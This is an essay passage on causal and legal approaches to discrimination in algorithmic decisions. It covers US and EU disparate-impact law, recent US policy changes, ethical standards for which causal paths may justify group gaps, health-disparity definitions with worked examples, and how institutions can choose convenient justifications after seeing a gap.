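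Dai and colleagues prove that a deliberate search finds much fairer models than picking one of the accurate models at random. They also show that the set of sufficiently accurate models grows very quickly as the company tolerates more error. These results are a best case because they count every possible way of assigning yes or no to N people, which gives 2ᴺ models before any accuracy limit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training might never find some of these models. Accuracy is also a poor measure of what a lender needs. A default usually costs much more than a repaid loan earns, so few banks would lend to someone with a 48% chance of repaying.

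How much accuracy a company must give up is a legal question. The Office of Legal Counsel would in effect not require it to give up any. It requires the employee to prove that the alternative is equally effective, and holds that an alternative whose cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable" is not enough. Under that standard, the alternative that approves 100 more women would fail even if the lender cared only about accuracy.

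Trying to reduce a disparity also carries legal risk. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A company that chooses a model based on its racial results may face the same accusation, especially if the model takes race as an input, as the models in Dai and colleagues' theory may. The Office goes further than Ricci and regards even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. This view is hard to reconcile with the third step, under which an employer is liable for refusing to adopt a practice whose advantage is a smaller disparity.

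### Attributes that the employer controls

Courts have long had to decide which attributes an expert may hold fixed, though they usually discuss this as a regression problem. The leading case on missing variables is Bazemore v. Friday (1986). North Carolina's agricultural extension service had kept separate Black and white branches until 1965, and Black employees still earned less after the merger. A regression for 1975 estimated that Black employees earned $395 a year less than white employees with the same education, length of service and job title. The lower court gave the regression no weight because it left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

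The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that leaving out a variable normally affects how persuasive a regression is, not whether a court may consider it. A regression can still be so incomplete that it is worthless. The employer had listed factors that might matter but had not shown that including them would remove the gap. In causal terms, differences between counties could explain the gap only if Black employees more often worked in the lower-paying counties.

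The opposite problem arises when an employer wants to include an attribute that its discrimination may have influenced. Lawyers call such an attribute a *tainted variable*. In James v. Stockham Valves (1977), a federal appeals court criticised a manufacturer's regression that held employees' skill levels and merit ratings fixed. The company's job assignments determined the skill levels, and its supervisors gave the ratings, so both could reflect the alleged discrimination.

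Academic rank raises the same question. Suppose a university pays full professors $100,000 and other professors $80,000, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women are full professors, men earn $92,000 on average and women $86,000. Comparing men and women of the same rank removes the whole $6,000 gap. Whether the gap is lawful depends on how the university decided whom to promote.

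This problem arose in Ottaviani v. State University of New York, in which women alleged that the university's New Paltz campus had discriminated against women in pay and rank. Their expert compared the pay of men and women with similar qualifications but left out rank because the university itself assigned it. The university's analysis included rank, which reduced the pay gap. The trial judge therefore had to examine the ranks at which the university had hired women and how it had promoted them. The judge found that the evidence did not show discrimination in those decisions, accepted rank as a legitimate explanation and ruled for the university. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 1989. It held that whether an analysis may include rank depends on whether discrimination has tainted rank at the particular institution.

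In the graph, rank is a mediator between sex and salary, and the block-set rule treats it like department at Berkeley. The taint inquiry distinguishes the two by who made the intermediate decision, since Berkeley's applicants chose their own departments but New Paltz chose its professors' ranks. An analyst can follow the courts' approach by first testing whether sex affects rank, with qualifications held fixed, before deciding whether to hold rank fixed when analyzing pay.

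Passing the first test does not rule out the hidden-ability problem. If women needed stronger records than men to become full professors, equal pay within that rank would mean the university was underpaying the women. Ordinary personnel data may not include the information on publications or teaching quality needed to detect this.

### Objective justification in Europe

EU law also separates direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is very difficult to justify (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023, *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*). Indirect discrimination is lawful if the employer has an *objective justification*, meaning a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means.

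The Court of Justice set out this test for pay in Bilka-Kaufhaus (1986). A German department store excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme unless they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. The exclusion affected far more women than men. The Court held that the exclusion was unlawful unless the store could show that it met a real business need and was a suitable and necessary way to meet that need.

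The necessity requirement partly overlaps with the American search for alternatives, but it places the burden of proof differently. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues explain that the party claiming a justification must prove it, including that no less harmful means would achieve the aim. In the bookkeeping example, if nobody knows whether the test is as good as the degree requirement, an American employee who has to prove that the test is equally effective would lose on that point, and so would a European employer who has to prove that the degree requirement is necessary. The same graph and data therefore lead to different outcomes because the burden of proof falls on different parties.

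### Conditional demographic disparity

European courts have often relied on common sense or rough statistics to decide whether a practice disadvantages a group. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, researchers at Oxford, proposed a standard measure for cases about algorithms, which they call *conditional demographic disparity*. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, within subgroups that have the same value z of some chosen attribute:

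disparity at z = Pr(woman | rejected, z) − Pr(woman | accepted, z)

Women made up 46.1% of the applicants rejected by Berkeley's six largest departments combined and 31.7% of those admitted, a disparity of 14.4 points. Calculating the disparity within each department and averaging the results, weighted by number of applicants, gives −1.9 points. The measure is thus a form of partitioning, and in each department it has the same sign as the risk difference.

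The size of the disparity can be very different from the gap in admission rates, because the disparity also depends on how many women applied. In department A, women's admission rate was about 20 points higher than men's, but the disparity is −9 points. In department B, a five-point gap in rates produces a disparity of less than one point, because 25 of the 585 applicants were women. A judge who used a single threshold for the disparity could overlook serious discrimination against a small group.

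Wachter and colleagues want the measure to give courts consistent evidence, and they leave judges to decide which attributes to condition on and how large a disparity is illegal. This is sensible legally, but it leaves the technical problem unsolved because the formula has no equivalent of the block-set rule. Conditioning on test score alone would produce the false ten-point gap in the invented two-major university, as conditioning on department would produce a false gap where hidden ability affects the choice of department.

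A judge also has to avoid conditioning on the practice in dispute. If Bilka's lawyers had compared part-time women with part-time men, they would have found no disparity, since the store excluded both. But they would have been assuming that part-time status justified the exclusion, which the store had to prove.

Other scholars object to reducing the law to a choice of measure. A 2023 paper on EU law and algorithmic fairness by Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues is subtitled "Why the Law is not a Decision Tree". Courts decide whether a justification is good enough by looking at the details of a case, and a measure cannot replace that assessment. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tested their method for reducing bias on three common datasets and found that it performed differently on each. They also think the lawfulness of a decision depends on the case and its justification.

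The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 7 June 2026, requires one specific kind of partition. It groups workers who do the same work or work of equal value. If men's and women's average pay in any such category differs by at least 5%, and the employer neither justifies the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria nor corrects it within six months, the employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives. The directive therefore allows the kind of work to be held fixed, but leaves the employer to defend any other explanation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk and requires their training data to be examined for bias, but does not prescribe how to measure it.

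### United States law in December 2026

The US federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement for the past 20 months. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The legal effect varies by field because the doctrine rests on a statute in some fields and mainly on agency rules in others.

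In employment, disparate impact liability rests on a statute, which only Congress can amend. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore tried to change how the EEOC interprets the statute. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting practices that are likely to conceal intentional discrimination. It relies mainly on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar reading of part of the Voting Rights Act.

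The constitutional concern is serious, and the Supreme Court expressly left it open in Ricci. But Callais was about voting, and under Griggs lack of intent is no defence. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC and neither is a court ruling nor changes the statute. Private employees can still sue under Title VII, and state laws still apply, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

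The disagreement also affects what a causal audit can prove. Under Griggs, an unjustified disparity caused by a diploma requirement is unlawful in itself. The Office treats such a disparity only as evidence about the employer's motives, which a plausible business reason is enough to rebut.

The EEOC has begun to act on the opinion. On 28 October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on using arrest and conviction records in hiring, EEOC officials announced. It also sent a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could keep using the guidelines after the withdrawal, National Law Review reports, but the OPM, which manages federal personnel, has already removed references to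 them from its regulations.

Credit law has changed more. Since 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* removed this reference and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Fair-housing and community groups and two firms that test lenders' models for bias challenged the change in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They did not seek a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect on 21 July, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

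A mortgage lender can still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, which the rule does not change. The rule therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and other lending unrelated to housing, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) explains. Two lenders who use the same model and the same postcodes may face different federal rules because one lends for houses and the other for cars. State laws against disparate impact also remain in force.

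Organisations that receive federal money have the fewest remaining federal duties to avoid disparate impact. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers them, prohibits only intentional discrimination, and agency regulations extended the ban to disparate impact. The Justice Department rescinded its regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). For a university like Berkeley, an admissions practice with unequal results but no discriminatory intent now carries little risk under these federal rules.

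No court or regulator appears to have based a decision on a path-specific effect. The lawsuits in the COMPAS research were hypothetical, and the agencies' 2025 and 2026 documents discuss practices, intentions and outcomes rather than causal paths. Judges are used to selection rates and regression coefficients, and they have come closest to judging a gap path by path when asking whether variables are tainted. When an employee challenges a specific practice, a simpler calculation fits the statute better. In the bookkeeping case, an expert could apply the degree requirement and the test separately to the same applicants, then compare the gaps each produces and how well the people each selects would do the job.

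## Which pathways ethics should permit, and who should decide

A path can be lawful and still be unfair. Congress took that view after the US Supreme Court's 1976 ruling on pregnancy, and changed the law. Criticising a law as unfair requires a standard from outside the law. Under four common standards, a path may be acceptable because the attribute on it is relevant to the task, because the person chose that attribute, because no earlier injustice produced it, or because someone other than the decision-maker is responsible for it.

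### Relevance to the task

Educational testing is a fairly clear case. Suppose two groups of pupils differ in how often they answer an algebra question correctly. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, accepts the path from group through ability to the answer and objects only to the direct path. A direct path would exist if, say, the question described a baseball game and confused equally able pupils who did not know the rules. Ability is a resolving variable here because the test exists to measure it. Suk adds that this judgement depends on the test's intended use. In an exam for sports journalists, knowing the rules of baseball might be part of the ability in question.

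By this standard, education is acceptable where the work draws on it, so an accountancy degree may count for an accountant but not for a cleaner. An applicant's choice of department is not a qualification, but a committee filling places in mathematics has to select from people who want to study mathematics. That choice is less relevant when the university decides how many places each department should have.

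Postcode is a harder case because "relevant" can mean either that an attribute helps to predict an outcome or that the decision ought to respond to it. A postcode can predict whether people repay loans even if living there is not evidence of how they manage money.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a health-care tool that shows how much the two meanings can differ. The tool covers about 200 million people in the United States each year and selects patients for extra care by predicting what their care will cost. Black patients face more barriers to care, so they tend to spend less on it. Only 17.7% of the patients selected were Black, and researchers calculated that correcting the bias would raise the figure to 46.5%. The barriers were relevant to predicting costs but misleading for the tool's purpose, which was to find sick people.

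### The person's own choice

Many egalitarian philosophers think that people may fairly end up worse off because of their choices, but not because of circumstances beyond their control. Of the pathways in the Berkeley case, this view most plausibly excuses department choice, since applicants chose where to apply, but group norms influence such choices.

The economist John Roemer gave a strict answer in his 1998 book *Equality of Opportunity*. He sorts people into types according to their circumstances and measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Suppose that schools encourage few girls to take advanced mathematics. On this measure, a woman who took more of it than 90% of women made as much effort as a man who took more than 90% of men, even if he took twice as many courses. Roemer attributes any difference between the two distributions to circumstance. So if sex is one of the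 circumstances, choice can never excuse an average gap between men and women.

This seems too strong. Some women may prefer literature to engineering after careful thought, and would object if a university treated their preference as a handicap. But accepting every choice is no better, because a woman who avoids a department whose professors refuse to supervise women has also made a choice. It is more useful to ask about the conditions in which people chose, such as whether applicants knew their chances in each department, had the preparation to apply elsewhere, and would have met hostility there. These questions have factual answers, although admissions records seldom contain them. The answers may differ between applicants, so choice may excuse only part of a gap.

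Personal choice is a weaker justification for letting education affect outcomes, because parents and governments make most of the important decisions about schooling while the person is a child. It is an even weaker justification for letting postcode affect outcomes for people who can afford to live in only a few districts.

### Injustice earlier on the path

Another standard rules out a path if an injustice helped to produce it. This conflicts with the relevance standard when people have had unequal access to a real qualification. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), Bernard Williams imagined a society that honours its warriors and has always recruited them from rich families. Reformers open the positions to everyone through a contest of strength, but the rich still win nearly all of them because the poor are undernourished. The contest correctly measures a relevant quality, but Williams thought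 the reform gave the poor very little real opportunity.

Which principle should prevail depends partly on how serious the consequences of ignoring the qualification would be, and on who would bear them. A hospital cannot hire an untrained surgeon to make up for bad schools, because patients would suffer. But a company that could teach bookkeeping in six weeks has a much weaker reason to reject people who never had the chance to learn it. In both cases the employer may legitimately use the qualification to decide who does the work today, but people who missed out on the training have a claim against whoever could have provided it.

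A strict version of this standard, under which any past injustice makes a path unacceptable, would rule out almost every path. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) studies racial gaps in the control of high blood pressure. Its causal graph traces the associations of race with education, insurance, diabetes and blood pressure partly to slavery, segregation laws and housing policy. Under the strict standard, a doctor could not take a patient's diabetes into account. An attribute's origin therefore cannot alone determine how a decision-maker may use it.

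The standard works best against using postcodes in districts that lenders once redlined, because doing so would repeat the original exclusion. How it applies to department choice depends on whether schools and families had unjustly steered women towards the crowded fields.

### Whose responsibility the path is

An institution might accept that a path is unjust but deny any duty to correct it. On this view, a lender may use incomes as they are, and society as a whole should deal with unequal pay. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), several of whom work for an Italian bank, point out in *Fair Enough?* that the Italian constitution gives the Republic the duty to remove economic and social obstacles to equality. They ask whether a lender should favour women over men with the same income if women's incomes are unjustly low, and admit that they do not know whether this would help to end the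 inequality in the long run. Favouring women could also do harm in the short run, because a borrower whose income is too low to repay a loan may default, whatever the reason for the low income.

This excuse fails if the institution helped to create the path. Berkeley did not choose where women applied, but it decided how many students each department could take. Regoli and colleagues describe a 2016 investigation of Amazon's same-day delivery service. In Boston, the service covered all the areas around Roxbury, a central neighbourhood that was 59% Black, but left out Roxbury itself. Amazon said demographics had played no part in its decisions. Although the company had not segregated Boston, it was responsible for the effects of the delivery boundary it drew. It later extended the service to the whole metropolitan area.

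The excuse is also weak if the institution can respond to a problem it did not cause. Jackson notes that a clinic cannot undo a patient's medical history but can, for example, consult a specialist. If it does this less well for Black patients, it adds to the gap. But he also warns that if an outside body ranked clinics by their results without adjusting for how ill their patients were, clinics might start avoiding patients with complicated conditions. So it can be right to count the influence of earlier illness when judging a country's health system but exclude it when ranking clinics.

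### How health researchers define a disparity

Health researchers have had to turn such principles into a working rule. Around 1999, studies kept finding that Black patients received fewer treatments than white patients, and Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health policy, to assess the evidence. The Institute's 2003 report, *Unequal Treatment*, separated three quantities. A *difference* is the whole gap in the quality of care. A *disparity* is the part that remains after removing the influence of clinical need, the appropriateness of the treatment and patients' preferences. *Discrimination* is the part of the disparity that comes from care providers' bias, stereotyping and uncertainty.

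The committee accepted a patient's preference as an explanation only if the patient fully and accurately understood the options. This is a practical version of the test for department choice, because it considers how people came to choose. Some studies found that minority patients refused treatment more often, but the differences were small and did not fully explain the gaps in care.

The committee also set aside "access-related factors", such as income and insurance. Congress had asked about differences that remained after accounting for them. Many later researchers leave out this exception when they cite the Institute's definition, so they count a gap caused by poverty or lack of insurance as a disparity. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, adopts this reading but acknowledges that the definition can be applied in other ways. A 2026 study of dementia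 diagnosis, *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, also omits the exception. It adjusts for age, gender, other illnesses, cognition and difficulty with everyday activities.

The two readings rest on different principles. The committee's wording suits studying how the health-care system treats patients who have equal access to it. The later reading assumes that medical need is the only relevant reason to give one patient more care than another. The choice matters a lot because access is very unequal. In 2022, 20.9% of Hispanic people under 65 had no health insurance, compared with 10.4% of Black people and 6.4% of white people, according to the National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024).

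A hypothetical clinic sees equal numbers of Black and white patients. It treats 20% of uninsured patients with low need. High need adds 40 percentage points to that rate, and insurance adds 20. Of the Black patients, 60% have high need and 40% have insurance. Of the white patients, 40% have high need and 80% have insurance. Need and insurance are unrelated within each group. The table gives the treatment rates after the analyst equalises the attributes allowed to explain the gap between the groups.

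| Allowed explanation | Black patients treated | White patients treated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Need | 48% | 56% | −8 |
| Insurance | 56% | 48% | +8 |
| Need and insurance | 52% | 52% | 0 |

Black patients receive less care than white patients with the same need, even though the overall rates are equal. The clinic has an eight-point disparity under the later reading of the definition, but no disparity if insurance is also an acceptable explanation.

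### Adjusting for health but not for income

Real data are harder to work with because illness and income are related. An analyst who reweights patients to equalise their health also changes the mix of incomes in each group, which removes some of the influence of income that the definition is supposed to keep. Cook, McGuire and Zaslavsky (2012) compared several ways of handling such problems in survey data on mental health care, and preferred a method that follows the Institute's definition.

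Choi's solution is to weight patients for everything and then undo the part of the weighting that concerns income and education. Let e(h, s) be the probability that a patient with health h and socioeconomic status s is Black, and let e(s) be the same probability given only socioeconomic status. The weights are

Black patients: e(s) / e(h, s)

white patients: [1 − e(s)] / [1 − e(h, s)]

Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain income and education are Black, but among those who also have a certain illness, 40% are Black. Each Black patient with that illness then gets a weight of 0.5, and each white patient with it gets 1.33. After weighting, Black and white patients of the same socioeconomic status have the same mix of illnesses, while each racial group keeps its own distribution of income and education.

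Choi applied the method to 5,380 intensive-care patients to compare how often Black and white patients received a right heart catheter, a thin tube for monitoring the heart. Doctors used it on 36.4% of the Black patients and 38.3% of the white patients, a gap of −1.86 percentage points. The table gives the gap after three kinds of adjustment, first with the mix of illnesses among all patients and then with the mix among Black patients.

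| Attributes allowed to explain the gap | Illnesses of all patients | Illnesses of Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Health, income and education, in a single model | −0.16 | +1.51 |
| Health, income and education, with a separate model for each income and education group | −1.33 | +0.64 |
| Health only | −2.44 | −0.35 |

The choice of adjustment can change the sign of the gap, and Choi concludes that adjusting for everything goes too far. But only the last two rows isolate the moral choice of which explanations to allow, because the health-only estimates start from the same separate models. Disallowing income and education as explanations changes the gap by about one point, roughly as much as fitting the models differently. Using a different mix of illnesses changes it by about two points. None of the estimates is statistically significant, so the data do not establish a disparity under any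 of these classifications.

It is even debatable which group received worse care. Choi treats less frequent use of the catheter as worse care because doctors at the time believed it helped, but the original study of these patients found that those who received it were less likely to survive.

### Allowable covariates

Jackson calls an attribute *allowable* if its contribution to a gap is fair, and separates this moral question from the statistical question of what an analyst must adjust for. With Y as the outcome and a as the values of the allowable attributes, he defines the disparity as

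Σ [E(Y | Black, a) − E(Y | white, a)] × Pr(a), summed over all values a

The departmental comparison at Berkeley with equal weights has the same form, with department as the allowable attribute.

Jackson's main example is a plan to reduce the racial gap in blood-pressure control by changing how doctors decide to intensify treatment. He draws up two lists of attributes. The first contains those that may fairly explain a gap in patients' results, and the second contains those that may guide treatment. Age and sex are on both lists. Black patients are typically younger than white patients, and younger patients tend to control their blood pressure better, so leaving age out would hide part of the injustice. Diabetes and initial blood pressure are on the treatment list only, because medical ethics requires doctors to consider them.

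Education and private insurance are on neither list. The analyst still needs them because they may influence both the treatment and the result, and ignoring them would distort the estimated effect of treatment. Jackson's formulas adjust for them without treating any of the gap as justified by them. His comparison shows that earlier methods often left the moral choice implicit.

| Method | May explain the gap in results | May guide treatment |
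|---|---|---|
| Natural direct and indirect effects | Everything | Everything |
| One kind of path-specific effect | Age, sex | Age, sex |
| Another kind of path-specific effect | Age, sex | Everything |
| Oaxaca–Blinder method, which economists use to divide up wage gaps, in its linear form | Nothing | Nothing |
| Jackson's proposal | Age, sex | Age, sex, blood pressure, diabetes |

An analyst who chooses a method from this table for statistical convenience also takes a moral position. Under two of the earlier methods, doctors could treat patients differently because of their education, and under the other two, doctors could not consider diabetes.

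The treatment list affects how many Black patients the invented clinic would treat. If the clinic treated Black patients at the same rates as white patients with equal need, it would treat 60% of them instead of 52%. This is higher than the 52% rate for white patients because more of the Black patients have high need. If insurance may also guide treatment, the clinic's current rates would not change.

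Jackson allows exceptions. Hospitals may consider a patient's expected social support when deciding whether to list them for a transplant, so a comparison would normally hold support fixed. But a researcher who wants to know whether unequal support keeps Black patients off the transplant list should let it vary. Which variables to hold fixed therefore depends on the purpose of the study as well as on the attribute.

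### What members of the public accept

Surveys suggest that many people judge whether it is fair to use an attribute mainly by its relevance, by which they mean that it increases accuracy. Regoli and colleagues report a 2021 study in which Albach and Wright questioned 2,157 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first round, relevance was by far the best explanation of why participants thought it fair to use an attribute. Albach and Wright then added the phrase "increases accuracy" or substituted it for "relevance", and concluded that most participants had meant this by the word.

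Regoli and colleagues warn that if this standard accepts any attribute that improves predictions, whatever its connection with sex or race, hardly anything will count as indirect discrimination. But the participants rated attributes rather than causal paths. Someone who accepts postcode as a useful predictor might reconsider after learning that lenders had once redlined the district.

People seem to judge a gap between groups differently when it has an explanation. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave 85 participants a hypothetical medical decision. Participants preferred equal outcomes when a model performed equally well for both groups or when they had no information about its performance. When its performance differed, they thought it fairer to preserve the difference, especially if it matched an imbalance in the training data. This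 standard is rather generous, since poor access to care may be why a group is missing from medical records. The sample is also small, and the experiment concerned differences in a model's performance rather than in people's qualifications.

There is much less agreement about whether an injustice exists. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports participants' ratings of how fair hiring and bail decisions are in general. The averages were on the unfair side, at −0.53 for hiring and −0.69 for bail, but the standard deviations were about 1.5 and 1.6. If the ratings followed a bell curve, roughly a third of participants rated each system as more fair than unfair. Telling participants explicitly about injustice in bail decisions made their judgements harsher, but this explained at most 4% of the variation. People would therefore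 disagree about the history as well as the rule if paths with an unjust history were barred.

These studies included no direct questions about paths. Researchers could adapt the design of *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), in which participants compare two defendants, one rated low-risk and the other high-risk, and say whether the difference in ratings is fair. Different participants see different versions, so an answer to one version cannot affect an answer to another. To study paths, researchers could show everyone the same two loan applicants from different postcodes, but tell only half the participants why one applicant lives where she does.

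### Who should decide

Analysts can work out what follows from each classification, but they have no special authority to choose one. Regoli and colleagues recall an earlier attempt to settle the matter with better measures. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in education and employment devised many mathematical definitions of a fair test, but by the mid-1970s they had found them incompatible. The work had mostly stopped by the end of the decade, partly because nobody could agree on the underlying ethical and legal principles.

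Employers know what a job involves, so they are good judges of what is relevant to it, but they benefit when more explanations count as acceptable. Courts can make an employer give reasons and can hear from both sides, but they act only after a complaint and apply existing law. The people affected often know things that no record contains, such as whether an adviser told women not to apply to a department. However, they may disagree with one another, and they include applicants who would lose from a change.

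A legislature can claim to speak for everyone, but a majority may be too willing to excuse a gap that harms a minority. Others may also later change the question the legislature asked. Congress asked about health-care gaps that income and insurance did not explain, and a committee wrote a matching definition. Researchers later dropped that definition's exclusion of gaps due to access. The newer definition may well be better, but neither Congress nor the committee approved it.

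The work could be divided according to what each party does well. A legislature or regulator could state the purpose of a type of decision and the attributes that normally serve it. An institution that wanted to add another attribute would have to justify it, and the people affected could challenge that justification before the institution used the attribute. The analyst would then calculate the gap between groups without having to decide which attributes justify it.

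### Choosing an excuse after seeing the gap

If an institution makes its own list of legitimate attributes, it can often find one that excuses its decisions. The clinic with an eight-point disparity can excuse it just by declaring insurance legitimate. Ten attributes allow 1,024 possible lists, and people outside the institution may not know how many it tried.

An employer can also create the attribute it needs to justify a pay gap, as a university can by assigning academic ranks. A company could split the same work into two job titles and give the better-paid title mostly to men, and a comparison within each title would then show no gap. Regoli and colleagues apply the term *fairwashing* to the selective use of simple methods to give a false impression that a system is fair. Other researchers coined the term for misleading explanations of opaque models.

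The obvious safeguard is to publish the list, with a reason for each attribute, before anyone calculates the gap. The Causal Cards described earlier could record this. Each reason should be specific enough for an applicant or a court to check and challenge, such as "bookkeepers use what this course teaches, and we cannot teach it in under a year" rather than "education is job-related." If the reason is that people chose the attribute, the institution should have evidence about the conditions in which they chose it.

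Another safeguard is to report the gap under several lists, as Choi did for heart catheters. In the clinic's case, the table shows that the verdict depends on whether differences in insurance may justify unequal treatment, and readers can apply their own answer. The analyst should not average the results, because a gap of −8 points under one principle and zero under another does not mean the true disparity is −4.

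Zanna and colleagues distinguish this kind of disagreement from uncertainty about the facts. Better data may show whether education influences a decision, but two people with the same graph can still disagree about whether education is a legitimate qualification or a sign of accumulated disadvantage. Zanna and colleagues want institutions to let people contest a finding when more than one causal account is defensible. An institution could still choose several lists that all suit it, so the complainant should be able to add one. In the case of the two job titles, a woman with the lower-paid title could ask for a comparison of everyone who does the same work, and the gap would reappear.
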